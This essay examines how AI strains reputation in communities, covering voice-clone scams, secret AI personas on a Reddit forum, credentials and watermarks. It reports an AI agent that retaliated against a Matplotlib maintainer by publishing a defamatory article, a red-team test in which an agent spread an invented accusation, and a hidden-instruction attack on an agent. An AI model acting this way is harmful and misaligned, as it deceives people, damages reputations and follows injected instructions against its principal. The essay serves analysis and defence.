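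The numbers from the signalling example show how this bet can go wrong. Suppose reviewing a newcomer's patch takes three hours and the patch saves the project one. Judged on the code alone, the review is never worth doing. But suppose one serious newcomer in twenty becomes a regular who saves the project 100 hours, and careless ones never do. The expected gain from a review, in hours, is then

1 + 5 × (chance that the author is serious).

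At 89 percent, the project gets back 5.4 hours for the three it spends. At 54 percent it gets back 3.7, still worthwhile. At 28 percent it gets back only 2.4, so maintainers are better off ignoring strangers, including the serious ones. AI could also make review worthwhile again, even at 28 percent, if an agent did enough of the checking to cut the maintainer's time to two hours and newcomers still got to know the people they might one day join.

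Balter's plugin is a good example of such a bet succeeding. In 2017 a stranger named Neil James reported a bug in it. Nobody could have told from the report that he would stay and make more than a thousand contributions. He did most of the work in nearly every year from 2019 to 2024, when Balter had drifted away.

The best reply to Cro is that a project whose agents do the routine work needs fewer new members, so each one is worth less than 100 hours. Lamb seems partly persuaded. He used to give newcomers priority because his projects needed programmers and because teaching people was an investment in the community, but he now plans to concentrate on people who use the software. Use is a sensible signal to replace effort, since someone who depends on a program has a reason to come back, but his plan offers less to students, who once learned their trade by contributing.

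Agents can write code for a project, but people still have to decide what the project should do and take over when its founders lose interest. Those people have usually started as outsiders with a problem to fix, and AI may give such outsiders less reason to get in touch. *Using AI in OSGeo projects* (Rouault, 2026) describes a new team that had built its software around one of the mapping community's oldest projects. The team sometimes worked around the project's behaviour instead of helping to improve it, and Rouault thinks AI had removed its members' need to talk to anyone.

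## Impersonation and false accusations

AI has made it easier to impersonate people and to make up stories about them. A bad patch wastes a maintainer's afternoon, but the maintainer knows which account sent it and can ignore that account in future. Reputation is harder to rely on when people can't tell who is speaking or whether a story about someone is true.

| Deception | Example on the tool-lending street | Requirement it breaks |
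|---|---|---|
| Posing as a known member | Someone phones Anna in Carla's voice and asks to borrow the drill | A name stays with the same party |
| Posing as an unknown person | A retired builder who doesn't exist joins the street's online group and recommends Ben | Sanctions hurt |
| Spreading false reports | An anonymous message accuses Dave of keeping Carla's ladder | Reports are mostly true |

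If Anna lends the drill to someone posing as Carla and never gets it back, the real Carla gets the blame. If the online group finds out that the builder doesn't exist, it can remove his account, but whoever invented him can rejoin as a made-up plumber. If people on Dave's street believe the message about him, his years of returning tools on time won't have protected him.

People did all of this before AI. The woman who faked illnesses in one support group after another had to keep up each story herself, whereas software can keep up dozens at once.

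### Calls in a familiar voice

Programs can now imitate a person's voice from a short recording. Criminals use these programs for "distress" scams, in which the caller sounds like a relative in trouble and begs for money. A family is a very small community, and its members trust each other enough to send money before checking the story.

In 2025, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million (*2025 IC3 Annual Report*, 2026). Distress scams accounted for just over $5 million, less than 1 percent of the total, while investment scams accounted for $632 million. Scams that target businesses, often by imitating an executive, cost $30 million across 135 complaints, or about $224,000 each.

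The figure for distress scams could be too low, because many victims never file a complaint and some don't realise that the voice was cloned. It could also be too high, because others may blame AI when the caller was a person doing a convincing impression over a bad line. The FBI believes that investment scams involve AI more often than victims notice, because total losses to such scams exceeded $8 billion. But the gap between that total and the losses reported as involving AI could also mean that most scammers still don't use it.

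Few people can reliably tell a cloned voice from a real one. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, found that listeners took a clone and the real speaker for the same person about 80 percent of the time and recognised a voice as AI-generated only about 60 percent of the time. Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, measured accuracy of 61 to 66 percent for the most convincing systems and 75 to 77 percent for the easiest to detect. Listeners improved with practice, but voice-cloning programs are improving too. *Same Speaker, Not Human* (November 2026) describes ordinary listeners as only slightly better than chance at spotting modern fakes.

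People can fail to detect a voice clone even when they know the speaker. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) cites an experiment in which listeners correctly recognised a clone of a university professor they knew in only 37 percent of cases. The experiment used one professor and one clone, so the exact number means little. Forensic examiners have a similar problem, according to *Same Speaker, Not Human*. They test whether two recordings sound like the same speaker, and a good clone can pass because it does. Anna's familiarity with Carla's voice may likewise only help her confirm that a clone sounds like Carla.

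Listening closely for a fake voice is a poor defence. Suppose that one in a hundred calls in Carla's voice is fake, and that Anna correctly identifies 60 percent of the fakes and 60 percent of the genuine calls. Out of 10,000 calls, she would catch 60 of the 100 fakes but also doubt 3,960 genuine calls, so only one in 67 of her suspicions would be right. She would do better to hang up and ring Carla's usual number. Some families also agree on a code word.

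Ringing back also protects Carla. Without it, she can only deny that she borrowed the drill, which a cheat would also do. A real cheat can now claim that the voice on the phone was a clone.

### Thirty-four people who did not exist

The best-documented case of AI posing as strangers took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers secretly ran 34 AI accounts there.

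According to *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026), the system generated sixteen possible replies to each post, had a language model choose the best in a tournament, and posted the winner after a random delay. For some replies, other models first guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity and politics from their earlier posts.

Many of the replies relied on invented personal histories. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed examined the 1,532 comments that the forum's moderators released and found that 43 percent claimed some kind of identity. Claims of personal experience appeared in 65 percent and formal credentials in only 4 percent. Personal experience suits a deceiver because readers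 can't look it up as they could a law degree.

The accounts were persuasive. On this forum, people award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 137 deltas for 1,783 comments. The researchers put their success rate at 18 percent for replies tailored to the reader and 17 percent for generic ones, compared with about 3 percent for human members. (Dividing 137 by 1,783 gives only 8 percent, so the researchers' percentages apparently leave out some of the comments.)

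It is unclear how much the false identities contributed, because the models may simply have argued well. The released comments don't show which method produced them, and nobody compared replies that claimed an identity with otherwise similar replies that didn't.

Members reportedly never noticed the experiment. The moderators learned of it on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, because the researchers told them, and they informed the forum's members on 26 April. Reddit banned the accounts, but they were no longer needed. The researchers faced more serious consequences. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team gave up publishing its results. These consequences were possible only because the researchers had identified themselves, which someone running the same accounts for a political party would be very unlikely to do.

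The forum also had 3.8 million users, according to *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025), so almost nobody there could have known whether a given stranger had really worked with trauma victims. The experiment shows how well invented people do where members can observe almost nothing about each other, so it doesn't establish that they would last in a group of forty.

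Small groups may be too confident that their members are human. A reader commenting under Retraction Watch's report belonged to a close-knit Reddit group about a 15-year-old video game, and had no doubt that its members were human because the reader knew many of them well. That is a reasonable argument about any members the reader has known for years, but a weaker one about those who joined recently.

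Exposing an impersonation also does harm. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at a Cornell University laboratory that studies online communities, asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. An honest newcomer with a painful story now has to overcome that doubt, much as newcomers did after the parents of premature babies discovered an impostor among them.

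### How many false reports honesty can survive

The condition for honesty to be worthwhile, q > c/b, assumes that everything people hear about each other is true. A small extension, simplified for illustration and not a published result, shows what happens when some of it is false.

Suppose lenders help everyone except those they have heard are cheats. A lender has heard a report about the person asking with probability q, and that report is wrong with probability e, the report error.

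1. Someone who always helps gets refused only when the lender has heard a wrong report, which happens with probability qe. Over one turn as donor and one as recipient, this person earns b(1 − qe) − c.
2. Someone who never helps gets refused when the lender has heard a correct report, which happens with probability q(1 − e). This person earns b(1 − q(1 − e)).

Always helping beats never helping when the first amount is larger, which simplifies to

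q(1 − 2e) > c/b.

When favours are worth three times what they cost, the largest error a group can tolerate depends on q as follows:

| Chance that a lender has heard a report (q) | Largest tolerable report error (e) |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 31% |
| 0.7 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 17% |
| 0.4 | 8% |

If a fifth of reports are wrong and q is 0.9, an honest member earns 1.46 and a cheat earns 0.84. With the same error rate and q at 0.4, the honest member earns 1.76 and the cheat earns 2.04. A well-informed group can therefore tolerate more false reports than a group that barely knows its members before cheating becomes more profitable than honesty.

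The formula treats slander and false praise as equally common, but they needn't be. If s is the chance that a report about an honest person is bad, and p the chance that a report about a cheat is good, the condition becomes

q(1 − s − p) > c/b.

False accusations and false praise weaken the incentive to be honest by the same amount. A person who has twenty fake accounts praise him can therefore do as much damage as one who has them attack twenty honest neighbours, and the praise is less likely to start a quarrel.

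The formula also treats errors as evenly spread, but a slanderer targets one person. If every lender on a street of 31 people hears the same lie about Anna and nothing false about anyone else, the average error is about 3 percent, well within the limit, but the error for Anna is 100 percent. If the lie persists whatever she does, she no longer gains anything by lending her drill.

Also, q and e are not really independent. The talk that keeps a street well informed also spreads lies, so a rise in q can bring a rise in e. Fakes can do damage even when nobody believes them, because fear of fakes can lower q. If residents of a street with q at 0.9 start ignoring half of what they hear, q effectively drops to 0.45, and the tolerable error falls from 31 to 13 percent.

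Finally, the formula leaves out the punishment dilemma. If Anna refuses Dave because of the false message about the ladder, neighbours who know the truth will think less of her.

### The agent that attacked a maintainer

The Matplotlib case of February 2026 shows how an accusation by an AI agent can spread. Matplotlib is a Python library for drawing charts, with about 130 million downloads a month. An agent called MJ Rathbun, running on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run AI agents on their own computers, sent it a patch to make the code slightly faster. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the patch because the project required a human who could show they understood the change. Shambaugh calls this decision routine in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

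The project had reserved the task for beginners. In a later post, Shambaugh explains that he found the possible improvement himself, and that he spent longer measuring it and writing it up than he would have spent making the change. He did this to give a new programmer an easy first contribution, and that effort is wasted on an agent that won't become a regular contributor. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth having.

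In response, the agent searched Shambaugh's past contributions for signs of hypocrisy and looked up personal information about him. It then published an article of about 1,100 words on its own website and linked to it in the discussion of the patch. In the article, the agent accused him of prejudice and claimed that he had rejected the code because he was insecure and afraid of being replaced. Some of the details were false. The agent later published an apology but left the original article up.

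The article was right about the central fact, that Shambaugh closed the pull request because it came from an agent, but wrong about his motive. A refusal looks bad to anyone who doesn't know the reason for it, as Anna's refusal of Ben did under image scoring. An accuser can therefore make someone look bad by describing a justified refusal as selfish, without inventing an event.

Shambaugh estimated, without a careful count, that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent. These generally appeared where someone had linked directly to the agent's article, rather than where people had read his account or the full discussion of the patch. People who read a long discussion may already be harder to fool, though. If a quarter of the reports in a community were wrong, honesty would still be worthwhile in the simple formula with q at 0.9, but not with q at 0.5. But the commenters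 were mostly strangers to the project, and nothing suggests that Shambaugh's fellow maintainers thought less of him.

Within days, the technology site Ars Technica published a story about the dispute with quotations that Shambaugh had never said or written, which came from a second AI system. According to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, one of the two reporters explained that he had been ill and in a hurry, and had mistaken ChatGPT's paraphrase of the blog for the original. Ars Technica withdrew the story the same day, and its editor-in-chief later apologised.

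Shambaugh sees the episode as an example of reputation working. Ars Technica had a reputation to protect, readers knew whom to blame, and more than 1,300 comments appeared under its statement. Ars Technica admitted that an AI tool had made up the quotations, but Shambaugh notes that some people took the withdrawal to mean that the wider story was factually wrong.

### Who was behind the agent

Nobody could put the same pressure on MJ Rathbun, because for days nobody knew who ran it. The operator eventually contacted Shambaugh but stayed anonymous. According to Shambaugh, the operator described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. They had told it to find bugs, send fixes and blog frequently about its work, and they mostly left it alone. When the agent reported comments from maintainers, the operator usually told it to reply without checking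 with them first. The operator said they had neither ordered the article nor read it before it appeared. After the complaints began, they told the agent to act more professionally, and they kept it running for six days after the article appeared.

The operator also shared the file that set the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to back down, to support free speech and not to be an asshole. It contained no instructions to attack anyone and none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safety training.

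People still disagree about how much the agent did on its own. The best evidence for autonomy is its activity record, which Shambaugh found showed it working day and night for 59 hours and publishing the article eight hours in. No human works such hours, so software was clearly doing most of the work. But a person could have sent it a single spiteful instruction at any time, and the public record wouldn't show it.

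Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 percent chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5 percent chance that a human posed as an AI. Before the operator came forward, 404 Media thought there was no way to know. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in a blog note that an OpenClaw agent might well make such an attack unprompted, but that an operator could just as easily have told it to. The operator's account doesn't settle the question, since an anonymous person who wants to avoid blame has good reason to say that the agent acted alone.

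People already had reason to doubt that seemingly independent agents were acting on their own. On Moltbook, four accounts wrote almost a third of all comments, and *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) concludes that one person controlled all four.

Whether the operator asked for the article makes little difference to who is to blame. Even if the agent wrote it unprompted, the operator knew about it once the complaints arrived and let the agent carry on. Anna would be responsible for her assistant's second refusal for the same reason. The answer matters more for how common such attacks will become. If agents can do this without a spiteful operator, careless operators can cause attacks too, and there are probably many more careless operators than spiteful ones.

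Anonymity was the bigger obstacle to any sanction. After Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, its GitHub account became inactive, but the operator's reputation is intact, and they could start another agent under a new name. To avoid a witch hunt, Shambaugh did not publish the clues he had found to the operator's identity. That was generous and also prudent, because a crowd with only a few clues could easily have accused the wrong person.

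### An agent that passed on a lie

MJ Rathbun published under its own name, but an accusation carries more weight when it seems to come from someone people trust. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) report such a case in *Agents of Chaos*. They gave several AI agents email accounts and a shared chat server, and twenty researchers tried over two weeks to make the agents misbehave.

In a later test, a researcher posed as one agent's owner and gave it an invented accusation against a named person. The agent emailed the accusation to its whole mailing list and to others outside it. It also tried to publish the accusation on Moltbook, and failed only because its account was suspended for an unrelated reason.

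Within minutes, several recipients had asked the researcher about the message. That is encouraging, since neighbours should ask questions when they hear something shocking. But the recipients were taking part in a study of misbehaving agents, so they had unusually good reasons to be suspicious. The test also doesn't show what people would have done to the accused if they had known and disliked him.

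One researcher managed to pass as an agent's owner after several others had tried and failed, but a single success doesn't show how often agents would be fooled. In another test, one agent warned a second that a researcher was manipulating it, and the two agreed on a more cautious policy. Agents that share opinions about people can therefore protect each other as well as spread slander. Which they do depends on whether they check who is talking to them, and this is harder for an agent that knows people only by their messages.

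### Whether meeting in person helps

Neighbors can correct a falsehood in ways that members of an online forum can't. If a message claims that Dave kept Carla's ladder, Anna can ask Carla or look in Carla's shed. A clone of Carla's voice can fool Anna, but Anna will soon see Carla in person and can ask her about it.

This probably helps, but no study seems to compare how quickly the two kinds of group correct false reports. The indirect evidence is mixed. In Sommerfeld and Milinski's experiment, planted rumours changed how people treated each other even when the true record was on the screen, so having the facts available isn't always enough. Distress scams also succeed in families, whose members know each other very well, because the caller demands money before anyone has time to check.

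The most worrying case, described in *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026), comes from a school in Maryland, where someone used AI to generate a recording in which the principal seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. He had to go on leave, and police protected his home because of threats to him and his family. Many people at the school must have dealt with him in person, but that didn't prevent the harm. One reason may be that colleagues who weren't in the room can't rule out that he said something, though they could check a physical claim, such as whether a ladder is in a shed. Another is that a recording spreads well beyond the school, and the threats may have come from people who had never met him.

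How much faster correction would help depends on how often new lies appear. Suppose that it takes a group D days to clear up a false report about a member, and that the next one appears T days later on average. At any moment, the chance that the current report about that member is false is

e = D/(D + T).

If D is 10 and T is 90, e is 10 percent. That is slightly too high for a group with q at 0.4, but no problem for one with q at 0.9. (This assumes that false praise of cheats is equally common.) If AI made lies so easy to produce that T fell to 20, e would rise to 33 percent, too high even for the well-informed group. That group could bring e down to 20 percent by correcting each lie in five days instead of ten. No real street faces so many lies, but the calculation shows that a group can keep up with a growing number of them if it corrects them faster.

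People can also respond quickly without meeting in person. Shambaugh answered the agent online and spent hours on the day of the attack writing his own account. He credits this with containing the damage, but points out that he was unusually well prepared. He already knew how OpenClaw agents worked, had removed much of his personal information from the internet, and had time to write. Someone without those advantages would need other people to speak up for them, and neighbours who have known the accused for years are more likely to do that than readers seeing the name for the first time.

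## Credentials for people, agents and content

Anna can look in Carla's shed to find out whether Dave returned the ladder. Members of a group that exists only online can't check such things in person, but they can ask for credentials, which are digitally signed statements. The signer makes the signature with a secret key, and anyone can verify it with the matching public key.

Suppose the street's online group gets a message from an account named Dave. Dave's AI assistant wrote it and attached a photo of Ben walking off with Carla's ladder. Credentials could answer three questions about it:

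- Does a distinct human being hold the account?
- On whose behalf did the assistant act?
- Who or what made the photo?

Each question needs its own credential, because proof that a person is real doesn't show that their photo is genuine, or vice versa. Even if all three answers are reassuring, the ladder may be unavailable because Carla lent it to Ben five minutes earlier.

### One credential for each person

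A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a distinct human being, which need not reveal who. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, argue that such proofs can withstand AI because it can't turn up in person or break modern cryptography. A credential of this kind works as follows:

1. A person shows an issuer some evidence from the physical world, such as a passport, a tax number or an eye scan.
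2. The issuer checks that it has not given this person a credential before, and then puts one on their phone.
3. When a website asks for proof, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof. This convinces the website that the phone holds a valid credential without revealing which one.
4. The phone also works out a pseudonym for that website, which stays the same on every visit and differs from the person's pseudonyms elsewhere.
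5. The credential expires after a while, or the issuer checks the person again, so that a stolen or sold credential stops working.

Reputation depends mostly on the pseudonym. In simplified form, the phone holds a secret number x that even the issuer doesn't know, and calculates

name = H(x, community),

where H scrambles its inputs so thoroughly that nobody can work backwards from the result. The same person always gets the same name in the same community, so if the street bans Ben and he applies again, he turns up under the banned name. Two communities that compare their membership lists see unrelated names.

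Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that nobody depends on a single institution. But each issuer can give Ben a credential, so a community that accepts m issuers allows him m names. He can cheat under all but one of them and keep the last for honest dealings. If a community of 40 accepted three issuers and every member cheated once under each of two names, it could suffer 80 frauds without anyone losing their place. To limit each person to one name, the community would have to accept a single issuer and turn away everyone without that issuer's credential.

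Even a limit of three names per person is a large improvement on no limit. Suppose ten neighbours truthfully report that Ben is a cheat, while he praises himself from 20 invented accounts. A lender who reads one report at random has a 67 percent chance of reading a false one. If Ben can praise himself from only three names, the chance falls to 3 in 13, or 23 percent. This chance that a report about a cheat is good is p in the condition for honesty with false reports, q(1 − s − p) > c/b. With no slander (s = 0) and q at 0.9, the left side rises from 0.30 when each cheat has 20 invented accounts to 0.69 when each has three names. If the cost-to-benefit ratio, c/b, is one third, this increase makes honesty the better policy again.

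### Eye scans and state wallets

The best-known system in use is World ID, from a company that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded. People enrol by letting a device called the Orb scan their irises. Nusca (2026), in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*, reports that Zoom and several financial companies, including Bain Capital, adopted it in October. Before a sensitive video call, an app uses the participant's phone camera to check them against the encrypted record from the Orb. A blue badge then appears beside them on the screen.

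Few people have enrolled in World so far. The company has struggled to win over everyday internet users, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026), and by its own count has verified about 18 million people. If they were spread evenly across the world's population, a street of 31 people would have about a 7 percent chance of including at least one. People still have to visit an Orb to get proof that they are human, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026).

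The European Union is taking another route. Its member states must offer residents a free digital wallet by December 2026, containing identity data that is unique to each person within the country. Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, has designed a way for ordinary websites to use these wallets:

1. Once per period, an issuer asks the wallet to prove that it holds valid identity data, without asking for a name or any other detail.
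2. The person's browser creates a batch of random tokens, and the issuer signs them blind. This is like signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper, where the signature reaches the slip inside but the signer never sees the slip.
3. When a website asks for proof, the browser spends one token. The website checks the signature and learns only that some person vouches for the visitor.

These tokens protect privacy extremely well but do almost nothing for reputation, because two visits by the same person to the same website look unrelated. The street's group could keep out programs that nobody vouches for, but it couldn't tell whether today's visitor is the one who kept the ladder. It would still need named accounts, and one person could open several with different tokens. Porcelli hopes for a later version in which each person has one pseudonym per website, but the pseudonym would change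 every period, and any bad reputation would be lost each time.

EU law already requires the wallets to create a separate pseudonym for any website that requests one. However, the current specification lets people hold several pseudonyms at the same website, or delete one and get another, so a cheat can use the wallet for whitewashing. The EU's technical framework keeps a limit on pseudonyms as a long-term requirement, but the current design doesn't support one.

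### Renting out a credential

People can also let someone else use their credential. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that guarantees based on credentials hold only to the extent that people can't resell or share the credentials and agents can't generate them.

The clearest case is Idena, a blockchain that tried to give each person exactly one account. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) covers its history from August 2019 to May 2022. Nikulin founded Idena, and both he and Berman held its currency. Every one to three weeks, all members had to solve six picture puzzles within the same two minutes. Bots couldn't solve the puzzles at the time, and very few people could solve them for more than one account at once.

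Idena also made it risky to buy an account outright. It locked a fifth of each account's earnings in the account, and a seller could destroy the account after the sale by withdrawing this money. Operators therefore relied on the original people to keep solving puzzles, at best paying them for it, and held the secret keys themselves. By May 2022, 23 operators controlled at least 40 percent of the accounts and received almost half of the rewards.

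Regular checks didn't prevent this, because the right person showed up every time. But Idena paid members between $2 and $14 per round, which gave operators money to collect. A credential that pays nothing should attract fewer operators, unless someone can use it for fraud.

Its price would then act like the entry fee F in the earlier calculation, where cheating pays if the gain exceeds the fee plus any dues. In 2023, Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem* reported a claim that fraudsters were offering iris scans from Cambodia for less than $30. It was unclear whether the scans were genuine or worked, and Worldcoin denied having a black-market problem. If a working credential cost $30, that price wouldn't deter someone who could use it to steal a $200 drill. Inventing twenty people to praise Ben would cost $600, which is too much for borrowing a drill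 but very little for an investment scam.

Unlinkable pseudonyms probably make renting a credential cheaper. A person on another continent will never need a drill from Anna's street, so they lose nothing by selling their only place there. If the buyer gets that name banned, the seller's good names in other communities are safe because nobody can link them to it.

Checking the holder's face at each use makes a credential harder to sell. World ID can do this on the holder's phone. *BioBind* (2026) describes a draft alternative that runs on a cloud server. Software in a protected part of the server compares faces and ties the result to both the credential and the website's request. This would stop a buyer who has only the phone, but not one who pays the seller to look into the camera whenever a website requires a check.

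### Exclusion and the power of issuers

Adler and colleagues estimate that 850 million people have no official identity document and that 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. If communities relied on credentials derived from state documents, many honest people could not join, and refugees would have particular trouble. A hostile government could also deny credentials to its critics. In Porcelli's design, a state that cancels someone's identity data prevents them from getting new tokens, but their existing tokens work until the period ends.

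An issuer that doesn't check applicants can also sign credentials for people who don't exist. Every community that trusts it will then admit these invented members, however good the cryptography is. The remedy is to stop accepting its credentials, but then its honest customers lose access too.

Giving each person one name for life would also make mistakes more harmful. Someone who lost their standing to a false accusation could no longer rejoin under another name, so a wrongful ban would exclude them for good.

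Bans don't have to be permanent to deter cheats, though. If a period of membership is worth as much as a period's dues in the earlier example, an eight-period ban deters the same cheats as eight periods of dues. When members can freely take new names, even a permanent ban is almost no penalty. A community that adopts lasting names can therefore be more forgiving.

### Following an agent's request to its principal

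Ben's assistant needs a different kind of credential because the lenders want to know whom it acts for. In 2024 Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving each running instance of an AI system an identifier, with information attached for anyone who deals with that instance. An identifier alone doesn't make anyone responsible, so Tobin South and colleagues proposed authenticated delegation, in which a signed statement connects an agent to its principal and lists what the agent may do. Their proposal builds on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, two standards that let people log in to one website with an account from another.

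Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, survey the methods now available. With these methods, a request to borrow Anna's drill could go as follows:

1. Ben logs in to the street's lending site under his usual name. He tells his assistant to borrow a drill for Saturday and pay a deposit of up to $50.
2. The assistant sends the login service its own credential and Ben's login token. The service returns a new token that lists Ben as the principal and the assistant as the one acting. The token permits one loan of a drill and a $50 deposit, and expires on Saturday night.
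3. The assistant gets a scheduling agent to find a convenient time. It passes on a narrower permission, which covers asking about times but not paying deposits.
4. The assistant requests the drill and signs the details of the request with its own secret key. Someone who had copied the token couldn't use it without this key.
5. The lending site checks the signatures, the expiry date and the permission. It then records that Ben borrowed the drill through his assistant.

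If the drill doesn't come back, the lenders know whom to blame. In the earlier formula for misplaced blame, hq > c/b, the record raises h, the share of informed lenders who hold the principal responsible. It also combines the histories of all Ben's agents, so he can't spread his failures among four of them.

The scheduling agent is the weakest part of this example. Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that lets every service in a longer chain trace the permission back to a person. Services also use different terms for permissions, so software can't reliably determine whether "arrange a loan" is narrower than "manage my Saturday".

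Many organisations do not identify their agents separately. In a survey that Otsuka and colleagues cite, 45.6 percent ran agents on shared keys and only 21.9 percent treated them as having their own identities. With a shared key, the lending site's records would show that someone with access borrowed a drill, but not which agent or for whom. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026), a report for Australia's government, also lists agent identity standards among the things still missing.

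A principal can stay anonymous if the delegation rests on a personhood credential. A website could limit how much each person's agents do and suspend anyone whose agents cause trouble, without learning who they are. Snow (2026), in *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*, reports that World launched tools in March that let verified people lend their proof of personhood to agents. An April press release on Business Wire promised per-person limits on agent traffic through a partner service that had not yet opened. But someone who wants to sue the principal still needs a legal name, which a personhood credential doesn't provide.

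### What a valid signature cannot prove

Every signature in this chain can be valid even if Ben never wanted what his assistant requested. For example, the listing for Anna's drill might contain a hidden instruction for agents to ask for her chainsaw too, and the assistant might obey. The site would refuse the request if the assistant's permission covered only one drill, but if it covered "tools", the request would be properly signed and the site would lend the chainsaw.

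Otsuka and colleagues explain that these methods authenticate the agent's container, such as its token or the process it runs in, but can't establish which instructions the agent followed or whether its next action will match its principal's intentions. One safeguard is an approval request sent to Ben's phone. This works for a chainsaw, but Otsuka and colleagues think it can't keep up with agents that take many actions quickly.

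An agent's valid identifier can also hide a change in the model behind it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking a running agent's behaviour against a profile of the model its operator declared. The paper combines this check with a time-limited delegation from a human principal, so that someone remains responsible if the check misses a change.

The neighbours can deter misuse without knowing what Ben intended. He allowed his assistant to borrow any tool, so he should return the chainsaw and limit what the assistant can borrow. His intentions matter more for his reputation, because a careless borrower deserves a better one than a thief. The neighbours will have to ask him what he intended, since the signatures are the same whether he was careless or stealing.

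Delegation also can't restrain an agent that doesn't need permission. Matplotlib's maintainers could have required MJ Rathbun to show a delegation from a lasting pseudonym, and then banned that pseudonym from the project. The agent could still have published its attack on Scott Shambaugh, because it used its own website.

### Signed records for photos and recordings

The photo of Ben with the ladder raises the question of provenance, meaning a checkable record of who or what produced a message, image or piece of code. The main standard for images and recordings comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A camera, editing program or AI generator that supports the standard attaches a record of how it made the file and what changes it made. It also calculates a short digital fingerprint of the content and signs the record and fingerprint together. If someone later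 changes the picture without updating the record, the fingerprint no longer matches.

Otsuka and colleagues note that OpenAI attached such records to images from its DALL·E 3 generator. But anyone can remove the record without affecting the picture, for example by taking a screenshot, and most other pictures have no record either.

Suppose that neighbours share 100 photos, of which 10 are AI fakes. All the fakes start with a record, but their makers strip it from 9. Of the 90 genuine photos, 20 carry a record from a camera. That leaves 79 photos without a record, and 9 of them, or 11 percent, are fake. Since 10 percent of all the photos are fake, the neighbours learn almost nothing from a missing record.

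If 85 of the genuine photos carried a record instead, only 14 photos would lack one, and 64 percent of those would be fake. A missing record becomes informative only once nearly all honest people use records. Honest people with older phones would then fall under suspicion.

A photo can mislead even when its record is intact. A camera can sign a genuine photo of Ben carrying a ladder, but the signature doesn't show whether he had permission. The camera can also sign a photo of a fake image on a screen. For most accusations on the street, the neighbours would learn more by asking Carla than by checking the record.

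### Watermarks

A watermark is a signal in the content itself, so it is harder to remove than an attached record. In images, it can consist of tiny changes to many pixels, some of which may survive a screenshot. A surviving watermark can also help a viewer find the original record in a database.

For text, a well-known design by John Kirchenbauer and colleagues changes the model's choice of words. After each word, a secret rule divides the vocabulary into two halves, and the model favours words from the "green" half. Text by a person should contain about half green words. If a text has T words and G of them are green, the detector calculates

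z = (G − T/2)/√(T/4).

A high z means that the text contains more green words than chance would explain. A 200-word text with 130 green words scores 4.2, which would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 texts. A 20-word message with 13 green words has the same share but scores only 1.3, and about 13 percent of human messages of that length would contain at least as many. Most requests, refusals and rumours on the street are too short for this method to work.

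Someone can also rewrite a longer text to weaken the signal. Adler and colleagues note that people who run openly available models can sometimes delete the watermarking step from the code. They add that a network of fake accounts can mislead people by sharing posts that humans wrote. No watermark or provenance record would reveal this, since the fake accounts misrepresent who agrees with the posts.

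### Legal duties to disclose AI

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act makes some of this disclosure compulsory. Suppliers of AI systems must ensure people know when they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious, and must mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable form. Businesses that publish deepfakes must say so. In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues wrote that the article would take effect that August. However, the European Commission had proposed in November 2025 to give existing generators more time to comply with the marking rule, so their deadline may be later.

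Most of these duties fall on companies. The Act's rules for users of AI exempt personal, non-professional use, so Anna doesn't have to tell Carla that an assistant wrote her refusal. However, the assistant's supplier may have to make that clear.

China has required visible and machine-readable labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. California's SB 942 also calls for machine-readable disclosure, but as of April 2026 the United States had no federal law on AI identity. Otsuka and colleagues found no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous agents, so a duty to disclose AI doesn't settle who must pay when an agent does harm.

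Disclosure laws will mostly reveal AI use by people and companies with something to lose. A scammer who clones a neighbour's voice is already breaking the law and won't label the call. If people come to expect labels on AI calls, they may trust the scammer's call more because it has none.

### Which parts of reputation each design supports

Reputation keeps people honest when others see what they do, reports are mostly true, names last and sanctions hurt. The designs support these requirements to very different degrees:

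| Design | Others see conduct | Reports are mostly true | Names last | Sanctions hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous proof of being human | No | Makes invented witnesses harder to create | No | No |
| Personhood credential with a lasting pseudonym | Lets a record build up | Limits invented witnesses | Yes, unless people rent names | Yes, because a banned member can't rejoin |
| Signed delegation | Shows whose agent acted | Shows who sent a report | Only if the principal's name lasts | Directs blame to the principal |
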